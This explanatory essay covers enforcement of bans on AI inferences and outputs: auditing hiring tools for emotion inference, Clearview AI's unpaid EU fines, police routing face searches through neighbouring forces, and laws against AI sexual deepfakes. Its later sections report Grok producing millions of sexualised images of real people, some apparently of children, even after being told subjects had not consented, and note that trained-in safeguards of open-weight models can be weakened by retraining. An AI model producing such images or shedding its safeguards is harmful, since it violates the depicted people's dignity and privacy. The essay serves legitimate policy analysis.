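An employer would notice 860 actors applying for one job. The regulator could spread them over many employers that use the same tool, but differences between the employers would make the effect harder to detect. It would do better to become a customer of the tool's vendor, since EU market surveillance law lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them for evidence. With its own copy, the regulator can read the scores directly, and scores contain far more information than a yes or a no. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and smiling adds 5. Detecting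 that difference would take about 140 videos in each of two separate groups. If the regulator instead compares each actor's smiling video with the same actor's neutral one, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 30 pairs are enough.

Regulators should expect some false alarms. If they test 100 tools, ten of which favour smiling applicants by this margin, the test will catch about eight of the ten. It will also flag four or five of the other 90 by chance, so more than a third of the flagged tools will be false alarms. That is acceptable for choosing which companies to inspect, but it would be a poor basis for a fine of 35 million euros.

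### An effect is not yet an inference

Suppose a second test confirms that the difference is real. The regulator then knows that a smile raises an applicant's chances, but still does not know whether the tool inferred happiness or anything else about how the applicant felt.

Several other mechanisms would produce the same 10% and 5%. The tool may have learned from past recruits to give higher scores for visible teeth, as it might for a tie. Recording facial expressions is not in itself illegal, according to the Danish leaflet. Smiling also changes the sound of speech, so the software may have transcribed one group's answers more accurately. Or the tool may not have used faces at all, and a human recruiter who watched the videos may have preferred the cheerful applicants, in which case no AI system would have inferred anything. Testing a purchased copy of the tool would rule out the recruiter's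 preference, but not the other two explanations.

More tests can narrow this down. The actors could sound cheerful with a still face, or look cheerful with the sound off. They could also raise the corners of their mouths in a way that no person would take for happiness. If the score rises with every sign of cheerfulness but not with the fake smile, the tool has quite likely learned to detect something close to an emotion. The evidence would still be circumstantial, and the company's experts would offer another explanation.

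The French ban covers anything with the "purpose or effect" of profiling a judge, so a regulator applying a rule like that could almost stop at the first result. Article 5 uses similar wording for manipulation, where a system's objective or its effect is enough, but not for its three bans on inferences. For those, a regulator has to show that the system makes the inference or that somebody intended it to. A brochure written by an intern can therefore be stronger evidence in court than 860 applications.

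A tool can breach the ban even if a test finds no difference in who it selects. It may calculate an emotion score and show it to managers without using it to select anyone, which no number of test applications would reveal.

### The auditor's need for restricted data

An auditor can test a system with actors who smile on request, but actors can't change their sexual orientation or religion for a test. To check whether a system infers sexual orientation from faces, the auditor needs images of people whose orientation is known. This is sensitive data under the GDPR, so the auditor needs an exception to hold it. The insurance regulator in the last section faced a milder version of this problem because it had to know customers' sex.

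The AI Act as adopted in 2024 let makers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in their own products. It did not give the same permission to journalists or university departments that want to test those products, although outsiders are the most likely to publish an unwelcome result.

Auditors can instead guess the missing attribute, but this makes their estimates much less precise. Suppose two equally large groups have true invitation rates of 10% and 5%, and the auditor assigns people to the right group 80% of the time. Because each labelled group includes some people from the other, the first group's measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%, and the second's is 6%. The measured gap is three points instead of five, so the auditor needs about 1,200 people in each group instead of 430. Worse, an auditor who uses software to guess people's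 sexual orientation from their photographs is doing what Article 5(1)(g) forbids. The exceptions for labelling datasets and for scientific research might cover some of this work, but few auditors will want to rely on them before they have been tested.

Consenting volunteers are the safer choice, but they are seldom typical. People willing to tell a stranger their sexual orientation probably differ from those who are not, and they might be easier for a system to classify. An authority could also ask a statistics office to hold the sensitive data and release only totals. The emotion ban is the easiest of the three to test from outside because testing it requires none of this.

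### When a user simply asks

All these methods assume a product built or sold to make the banned inference. With a general-purpose model, a manager can upload an interview recording to a chatbot and ask how nervous the applicant seemed. An inspector would find no brochure advertising the feature and no emotion score in the code. A matched test of the employer's official hiring software would also find nothing, because the manager used the chatbot separately. The only direct evidence is in a chat log that the applicant doesn't know exists.

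The Commission's guidelines are clearest about the employer. An organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority is a "deployer", and a deployer that infers emotions at work breaks the ban even if the maker's terms of use forbid such inferences. Individual employees who follow the organisation's procedures are not deployers. The guidelines are less clear about a manager who ignores those procedures and uses a private account. The employer can say that it never authorised this. The manager may count as a deployer himself, because he is acting professionally and the exemption for personal use does not apply. No court has yet had to decide this, and an authority would probably pursue the employer first, because it has the files and the money.

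The same question is lawful in private life. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their date looked bored has none of a deployer's duties, and the Commission gives the example of an autistic person who uses emotion recognition in everyday life. The model does the same thing in the banned and lawful cases, which differ only in setting, and its maker often can't see the setting.

For this reason, the Commission limits what it asks of makers. In general, a maker must not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a forbidden way, and must build in feasible and proportionate safeguards. But where a ban depends on a specific purpose, as the bans on inferences do, the Commission accepts that the maker may be able to do little in advance. The maker can exclude the use in its terms, explain the rule in its instructions, and act if it learns that a particular customer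 is breaking the rule. Its monitoring must not become general surveillance of customers.

It makes sense for the user to bear most of the responsibility, because only the user knows whether the face on the screen belongs to a job applicant or a friend. A maker could instruct its model never to comment on anyone's feelings, but that would take a lawful and useful function away from the autistic user, and a manager could still ask for a description of the applicant's hands and voice and infer the applicant's feelings himself. But users are also the hardest to catch. A company that runs a chatbot for millions of people could search its logs for interview recordings far more easily than a regulator could visit every employer, but it has little reason to look, because it has to act only if it knows about the misuse. If the employer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the maker has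 no logs to search.

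## Getting a banned inference from an outside supplier

An organisation that is banned from making an inference can ask someone else to make it. For example, a police officer can email a suspect's photograph to another force, which runs the face recognition search and sends back a name. If the law only forbids the officer's force from running the search, this is avoidance, because the officer has obtained the name lawfully. If the law also forbids using the result, it is evasion, but the only proof may be an email that nobody outside the two forces will read.

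Face recognition, which infers who someone is from measurements of their face, has the longest record of this. The supplier may be a company abroad or a police force in the next town. (Someone who orders a home DNA test from another country, or downloads a foreign open-weight model, exploits the same gap.)

### A supplier abroad

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells searches of a database of faces. Its programs crawl the public internet and copy photos that show a face, along with details such as the page's address. An algorithm turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for two photos of the same person. When a customer uploads a photo, the system computes its vector and returns the stored photos with the closest vectors, according to the summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*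 (2025). A link to a social media page often gives the person's name. The database held more than 30 billion photos according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), and a year later the company claimed 60 billion.

The search works the same way wherever the person in the photo lives. A police officer in Texas can find someone in Milan whose cousin posted a wedding picture, and that person will probably never hear about it.

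Several European data protection authorities found that Clearview had no legal basis for any of this. The Italian authority banned it from collecting more photos of people in Italy and ordered it to delete those it had, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022), a summary on the website of the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities cooperate. Greece gave similar orders (EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, 2022), and so did France. The Netherlands imposed the largest fine and issued four orders to end continuing breaches (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*). Austria held the company's practices illegal in 2023 but did not fine it, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*.

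The payment column below relies mainly on the Austrian privacy group noyb, which is not a neutral source because it has brought complaints against Clearview since 2021. But Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) also reported that the French and Greek authorities had failed to collect their fines.

| Authority | Decision | Amount | Paid by October 2025? | Appeal |
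|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | No | None |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | In dispute | Before the Court of Appeal |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | No | None |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | No | None |
| France (for ignoring the first decision) | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | No | None |
| Austria | 2023 | No fine | n/a | None |
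| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | No | None |

### Why the fines go unpaid

The authorities managed three of the four steps that enforcement requires without much trouble. They learned of the breach from newspapers, proved it, and attributed it to Clearview, but they failed to punish the company. The euro fines add up to €95.7 million. If there were a 1% chance that Clearview would ever have to pay, their expected cost would be €957,000.

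An authority normally collects an unpaid fine from the debtor's bank account or property. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) reports that Clearview has said it has no place of business and no customers in the EU. There may therefore be nothing to seize there, and the authority would have to ask an American court for help. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in disputes between private parties, but by long tradition they don't collect fines for foreign governments.

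Larger penalties do not solve this, because Clearview could ignore a second penalty as easily as the first. The French authority, the CNIL, gave Clearview two months to stop processing data on people in France and to delete what it held. When Clearview did not respond, the CNIL imposed a further €5.2 million penalty, as EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) reports. The CNIL had threatened €100,000 for each day of noncompliance, so the further penalty equals 52 days.

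Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said the company could not delete French residents' data because a photo does not reveal whether a person is a French citizen (The Local's *France slaps fine on face recognition firm Clearview AI*). The order concerned people located in France, so citizenship was irrelevant, but a photo doesn't reliably reveal residence either. The Italian authority found that Clearview held geolocation data, so the company could have removed photos that those data placed in France. That would have deleted some tourists' photos and missed those of many residents. To do the job properly, Clearview would have to make another inference about the billions of people in its database, namely where each of them lives.

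### The British case

Clearview contested the decision only in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, but Clearview argued that the ICO had no power to do either. The First-tier Tribunal agreed in October 2023, holding that Clearview's activities fell within the GDPR's territorial reach but outside its subject matter, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Clearview was serving foreign police forces and governments, whose own activities European data protection law does not regulate.

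The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025. It held that a private company does not escape the law merely because its clients are foreign states. The GDPR covers a foreign company whose data processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour in the territory. The tribunal decided that automatically collecting and sorting data can count as monitoring, even if nobody is watching, when someone might later use the data to profile a person. It also decided that a company is covered when its customers do the monitoring. The case then had to go back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the notice were justified.

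Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, according to an update to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026) reports that the company denies that it monitors anyone, or that its processing relates to monitoring by its clients. Failing that, it argues that any such processing is exempt because it serves foreign states. Rijo takes this account from a court document by Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case, so Clearview would probably describe its arguments differently.

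The fallback argument has some merit, but the Upper Tribunal's answer seems better. If a police officer in Texas investigates a robbery there and the robber lives in Leeds, a British deletion order does limit what the officer can find out. But the order binds a company, and the Texan police remain free to investigate by other means. If the argument succeeded, any company could sell inferences about British residents free of British data protection law, as long as it sold them only to foreign governments.

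*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business. That may be an exaggeration, but it fits the company's claim that it can't tell whose faces it holds. A victory for the ICO would establish that British law applies to Clearview, but the ICO would still have to collect the fine, and it would face much the same difficulty as the French.

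### Who else can be made to comply

Authorities can reach the customers more easily than the supplier. Sweden fined one of its police authorities in 2021 for using Clearview, according to *Clearview fined again in France for failing to comply with privacy orders* (2023), and the Dutch authority warned Dutch companies that using the service was also illegal. If Clearview really has no European customers, this is the greatest success of the European rules, because police and companies there have many reasons to want such a tool. In 2024, Germany's governing parties proposed letting the federal police search similar databases, after journalists using a similar tool helped find a terrorist who had been in hiding for decades. But pressure on customers protects Europeans only against searches by other Europeans, because their photos remain available to Clearview's clients elsewhere.

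After the Dutch fine, the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would also look into holding Clearview AI's directors personally liable. According to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, Wolfsen argued that directors are liable if they know about a breach, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. Under that test, even a fine the company ignores has some value, because it makes it harder for a director to claim ignorance.

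In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. Prosecutors may decline to act on it. If they did act, the managers could face prison and European countries could help each other arrest them, which noyb expects to matter most if the managers travel to Europe. This threat works even against people with no assets in Europe. It would be weaker against a manager who stays in the United States, which is unlikely to extradite anyone for building a database that American police use every day.

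The European orders described above were all addressed to Clearview itself. A regulator could also put pressure on the firms that host the database or process payments, but it isn't clear that this would help. A hosting firm with European offices would risk penalties there, but Clearview could move to a firm with no offices in Europe. Payment firms have stopped many websites from selling to the public, but they have much less power over a company whose customers are police departments that can pay by bank transfer.

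The last option is a court in the supplier's own country, which has a better record. By May 2023 Clearview could no longer sell its main database to private clients in the United States, SecurityWeek reported. Its earlier users had included Walmart and Bank of America, according to noyb. Separate lawsuits, consolidated in Illinois, led to a settlement in June 2024 that lawyers thought could be worth more than $50 million (ABC News' *Clearview AI fined $33.7 million by Dutch data protection watchdog*). A federal appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* explains that the judges wanted a representative of the nationwide group of claimants to agree to such "meager" benefits first. The ruling leaves claimants without compensation for now, but their claims are in courts that can reach the company's money.

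American courts can't be expected to shut the supplier down for Europe's sake, and parts of the American government want its services. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations.

### A supplier next door

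The same thing can happen within one country, even though the authorities there could in principle seize anything they liked. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen American cities had such bans by January 2021. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) described police pointing to loopholes in them. By 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had bans. Each ban applied only to police in its own jurisdiction, and police in neighboring jurisdictions often had Clearview accounts.

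MacMillan (2024), in an investigation for the Washington Post, found that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring agencies for help with facial recognition searches. San Francisco police requested at least five searches. Two officers asked a regional centre that shares intelligence between police agencies to identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked the police in nearby Daly City. None of the searches produced a match.

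These requests became known because the city's ordinance requires the police to report every year on their surveillance technology. The department disclosed the requests to the board of supervisors, and a campaigner gave the document to MacMillan. A police spokesman agreed that the requests broke the ordinance. The department's internal investigators examined all five, but the city imposed no consequences on the department, and the spokesman would not say whether any officer had been disciplined.

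Austin's case was more serious, because the searches seem to have worked. Its officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, who had access to Clearview. Austin officers had requested six of the searches by email, and it was unclear whether anyone had requested the other seven. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives passed his name around. "That's him! Thank you very much," one detective replied to a set of photos. The man in the photos was later charged with aggravated assault.

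MacMillan learned of this from public records requests and confidential sources, so the count is a minimum. A request made by telephone, for example, would have left no email to find. The Austin police said nobody had authorised the searches and that they would review the cases.

In New Orleans, officers received matches without asking for them. A private camera network compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent alerts to the police, although the city's rules allowed only requests about particular suspects. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans facial recognition cameras* (2025) made this public in May, a month after the police superintendent had suspended the automatic alerts. This arrangement is harder to control than a favour between detectives, because a city's ban on police use usually does not cover private bodies such as the network's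 owner. San Francisco's ban, for example, does not cover cameras that belong to businesses or residents, as TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* noted when the ban passed.

In each city, a disclosure rule or a reporter exposed the practice. Defendants could rarely have exposed it themselves. MacMillan found that investigators seldom mention face recognition in their reports, and that prosecutors in most places do not have to tell the defence about it, because the police treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence.

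### Forbidding the result as well as the search

The obvious fix is to forbid officers to use the result, whoever ran the search, but the 13 searches happened even though Austin's council had already done this. Its June 2020 resolution bars city employees from using face recognition and also "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger.

The resolution's wording still affected what the emails proved. If it had banned only searches, Austin could have answered that Leander had carried them out, lawfully and on its own account. Because it also covered results, a detective who acts on the match has broken the rule, and his thank-you note is evidence against him. A ban on results therefore makes a breach easier to prove and attribute, but does little to help anyone notice it.

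Unsolicited results complicate any such rule. In 2020 the regional intelligence centre gave San Francisco police a face recognition lead in a case about illegal gunfire. The police said they had not asked for it and had identified the suspect by other means. The centre's director told MacMillan that if his analysts identify a possible murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". Banning officers from receiving results would punish them for what other people send, while banning only requests would encourage other forces to send results unasked. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of San Francisco, believes unrequested results were common, and that police circulated pictures of suspects in the hope that a neighbouring force would run a search. The police called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

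A city could let officers receive an unsolicited match if they record it and don't act on it. But a detective who has read a name can't forget it, and may soon find other reasons to suspect that person.

### Keeping the evidence out of court

Courts could refuse to hear evidence that the police obtained through a forbidden search. Excluding only the match itself would achieve little, because prosecutors hardly ever present it, so the rule would also have to exclude the evidence that the match led to. In one of the Austin cases, prosecutors said that the man charged with robbing a shop had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had worn the same clothes in a video on social media. A court that excluded the tattoo and the video might have to let an armed robber go because of an email between two police forces, and many judges would look for a way to avoid that.

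The rule would also need a duty to tell the defence about every search, since defendants can't object to searches they don't know about. This duty may well be more useful than the exclusion. It imposes little burden, doesn't free anyone automatically, and gives defendants, who have the strongest reason to look for breaches, the means to find them.

Prosecutors can achieve some of the same effect without a new rule. Boudin said he was wary of prosecuting cases that might rest on information the police had obtained in breach of the ban. A detective who expects the district attorney to drop a case has good reason not to ask for the search. But this deterrent depends on who the district attorney is and whether they find out about the search.

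### Logs at both ends

San Francisco's reporting duty is the only one of these remedies that clearly revealed breaches. Its weakness is that the police write the report themselves. The San Francisco Police Department's website lists annual reports on other technologies up to 2024, but an addendum on face recognition only for 2022. This could mean that officers stopped asking for searches after the first disclosure, or that the department stopped recording them.

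A second log, kept by whoever runs the search, would help to tell these apart. Suppose the requesting force's log shows ten searches, the supplier's log shows twelve, and six appear in both. The supplier's log then contains 60% of the searches in the force's log. If it contains the same share of all searches, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. The two logs together show 16 different searches, so about four appear in neither. The estimate is too low if the officers agree to leave the same searches out of both logs, but it is still better than relying on a single log.

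Clearview can easily keep the second log, because every search goes through its system. It already forbids police customers to share their accounts, and in 2023 it told them it would restrict the export of results. The Leander officer seems to have got round this by pasting pictures into emails. Requiring him to enter a case number and the name of the force that wanted the result would have been more useful. He could have lied, but doing a colleague a favour would then have meant the greater risk of falsifying an official record.

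Austin can't impose such a rule on Leander, and San Francisco can't impose one on Daly City, but a state can because its law binds the police in both cities. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, Ricky Burgess, then a member of the city council, called the bill "window dressing". He warned that the police were already using face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, over which the city had no control.

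### What the bans did stop

Burgess was too pessimistic about city bans in general. San Francisco's police tested face recognition between 2013 and 2017, and without the ban they might well have bought a system by now. The department's public inventory of surveillance tools includes licence plate readers, body-worn cameras and phone forensics software, but nothing described as face recognition. Its officers had to ask neighbouring police departments for help, which suggests they had no tool of their own.

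Austin's 13 known searches took place over about 20 months, or one every six or seven weeks. Even if the true number was several times higher, a city police force with its own accounts would probably have run far more. The ban turned a routine search into a favour that detectives had to ask, often of someone they had never met. It also kept the city from scanning crowds with its own cameras. Searches through Leander could not replace that ability, though a private camera network like the one in New Orleans could.

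## Bans on AI-made sexual images and the tools that make them

Since 2023, Britain, the EU and the United States have all passed laws against one class of AI output, sexual images of real people. Such an image is itself evidence, and the person it depicts has strong reason to complain, whereas a banned face search may leave no trace except an email.

The laws target four acts: making an image, sharing it, supplying a tool built to make such images, and running a general tool without doing enough to prevent them. The rules on making and sharing images apply to individual users, and the rules on purpose-built tools apply to sellers of "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The rules on general tools apply to companies that mostly do something else, such as xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

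### Four targets in three legal systems

The table covers images of adults. Separate and older laws cover sexual images of children.

| Target | United Kingdom | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | A crime since February 2026 | Left mostly to national law | Outside the Take It Down Act |
| Sharing it | A crime since January 2024 | National crimes, due everywhere by June 2027 | A crime since May 2025 |
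| Supplying a purpose-built tool | A crime under an Act of April 2026, start date unclear | Ban in force since 2 December 2026 | Outside the Take It Down Act |
| Failing to prevent it in a general tool | Duties on platforms, but not on all chatbots | Ban in force since 2 December 2026 | Platforms must remove images, not prevent them |

Britain has gone furthest against individuals, because making such an image there, or asking someone else to make one, is a crime even if nobody else sees it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added an offence of creating or distributing nudification tools, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It is unclear whether this offence is in force. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave 29 June as the Act's expected start date, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), written after that date, reports that only certain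 provisions took effect then. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a further offence aimed at AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material.

The EU added its ban to Article 5 of the AI Act through a regulation published on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that the agreed text covers systems marketed for making the banned images, systems marketed without reasonable safety measures, and deployers. Private users are not deployers, so a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home breaks the law only if his own country forbids it. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who make and publish such images, but not people who only make them.

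Under the American Take It Down Act, anyone who knowingly publishes a real or fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without their consent faces up to two years in prison. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has also passed a 48-hour rule and a duty to prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

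The EU's rule on general tools comes closest of these laws to a capability ban, but it is less strict. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), the provider must build in adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The model may still be able to produce these images, and one successful attempt would not prove that the safeguards were unreasonable.

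### What Grok allowed, and how much it produced

On 29 December 2025, a new feature let users of the social network X alter photos of real people with Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Elon Musk owns both companies. Grok would remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. It posted the results publicly on X.

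The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute.

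With a sample of 20,000, chance could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualised image affects the total much more. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. It did not examine the original photos, the requests or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million therefore include some lawful images. The new EU ban covers depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities, so many of the bikini pictures might fall outside it as well.

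CCDH's estimate that 23,338 of the images sexualised children is less precise, because it implies that the sample contained only about 101 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Even the lower figure is appalling for eleven days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible on X on 15 January.

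### What the company and the regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. Because the blocks and the investigation came in the same fortnight as other pressure on X, nobody can say which of them led X to add the restrictions.

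Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI, the company that made Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. Ofcom could still pursue X, where the images circulated.

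Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It stopped assessing, for the time being, X's duties to protect children from harmful content after X fixed a fault in its age checks. By then Ofcom had not issued the provisional findings required before it can decide to impose a fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

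Canada reached a conclusion sooner but had less power to act on it, because its privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, can't fine anyone or order changes. He opened an investigation on 15 January and found on 11 June that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards (Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026)). He recommended that X suspend the function until it had comprehensive safeguards. The companies rejected the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026)). xAI still agreed to some of his recommendations, including looking for problematic content instead of waiting for complaints.

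The European Commission has been investigating X since January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case still had no outcome when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed it on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X had filed three annual risk reports. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is part of X's service or a related system, and asks whether Europe needs new rules or only needs to enforce the old ones.

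The new ban removes one argument because it applies to the AI system directly, whether or not a platform treats that system as part of its service. But the AI Office would handle a case against Grok, and it is part of the Commission, which has spent most of a year on the first Grok case.

Later reports suggest that the restrictions did not fully work. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the service. Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The News International gives no date for those tests, which may predate some of xAI's changes.

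Tests like these show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. If new restrictions had stopped 99% of the images in CCDH's estimate, that would have been a huge improvement, but Grok would still have produced about 30,000 in eleven days, or nearly two a minute, and a reporter could easily have got one. Someone would have to repeat the January sampling to measure the restrictions' effect. No regulator appears to have fined X or xAI over the images by early December 2026.

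### Dedicated sites and apps

A nudification site that stopped undressing people in images would have no business left, unlike a company such as xAI. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

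The sites' main concession to the law was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. The investigators tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent person, to avoid harming anyone. None of the sites refused the picture because of its content, and six displayed a nude result for free. This does not strictly prove that the sites would break the law, because an invented person cannot withhold consent. A regulator would face the same difficulty, so Mantzarlis proposes either full access to how the sites process photos or a legal safe harbour for tests with donated photos of real people.

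The October visits give a baseline for measuring the ban's effect, but a fall in visits to these ten sites could overstate it. If a site lost a million visits and a copy under a new name gained 900,000, the net fall would be only 100,000. The sites could also block European visitors and keep about five-sixths of their audience.

Many of the operators, like Clearview, may be out of reach. But nudification sites sell to the public, so they depend on more companies that are within reach than Clearview does. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta. On the day the ban began, the European Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading.

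In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). By October, Apple had banned apps that generate intimate images without consent and had forbidden developers to hide harmful features during its review, according to *Deepfake Protection* (2026), a post by the face recognition company CaraComp. The second rule may matter more, since an app can pass review as an ordinary photo editor. Grok remained in Apple's store under the new rules.

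Closing websites has had mixed results. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) found that 47 entries from a major sexual deepfake site still appeared in Google more than a month after the site was seized. Shultz also reports that the people who make these images moved to less visible places after several large collections closed. A searchable public collection is probably worse for a victim than a file in a private chat group, but the private file is much harder to find.

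Shultz checked 5,872 members of the EU's national parliaments and found 138 women and nine men depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Exposure was no lower in countries with specific laws against deepfakes. This is only weak evidence that the laws fail, because the images may have been made abroad or before the law passed, and countries with a worse problem may legislate sooner.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in six women in the European Parliament is affected, but "affected" covers several situations. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images live on a website. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's portrait and biography next to a link to a nudification tool. For others, the search engine listed a page whose content might have disappeared or never existed. A takedown law can help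 the eight, but a gateway page shows only an ordinary portrait, so there may be no illegal image to remove.

### The remainder that no service can switch off

At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it on their own computer without contacting the company that made it. The company therefore cannot see or refuse their requests, close their account or give logs to the police.

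Safeguards that a company places around a model, such as a filter that checks each finished picture, stay behind on its servers. Safeguards that it trains into the model travel with the file, but anyone with the file can train it further and weaken them. If the maker later releases a safer version, the old copies still work. (Filtering the training data, so that a model never learns to produce such pictures, is a separate approach.)

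Hosting platforms can still make such models harder to get. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, the European watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of the nine top image tools on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face would undress a woman on request and that only 3% had any moderation. Removing those tools would stop people who want a quick result in their browser, but not those who already have a copy and know how to run it. It is unknown how many people are in the second group, but ease of use surely contributed a lot to the 3 million images made with Grok's feature.

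### Easier to enforce than a ban on an inference

An AI-made sexual image is itself most of the evidence needed to show what the software produced. By contrast, a regulator who suspects a hiring tool of inferring emotions may need hundreds of test applications, and can still end up arguing about what the tool inferred. It doesn't matter whether the software had any information about the victim's body, just as a profile of a French judge can be illegal even when it is wrong. Using proxy data doesn't help the offender avoid the ban either, because the law applies to the image regardless of the data used to make it.

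The public also loses little from this ban, whereas France's ban on profiling judges took away information that researchers, reporters and litigants had good reasons to want. Refusing to make any sexual picture of a real person prevents legitimate uses by some consenting adults and a few artists, but by almost nobody else. A general image service can therefore set its safeguards to err heavily on the side of refusal.

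Victims help to find breaches of the bans on sharing, but they don't know about images that the maker keeps to himself. Britain's offence covers making such an image, yet the police will usually learn of it only if they search his computer for another reason or he shows it to someone. Even published images can go unnoticed. Shultz and colleagues had to search for 720 names across 200 websites to find out which members of the European Parliament were affected.

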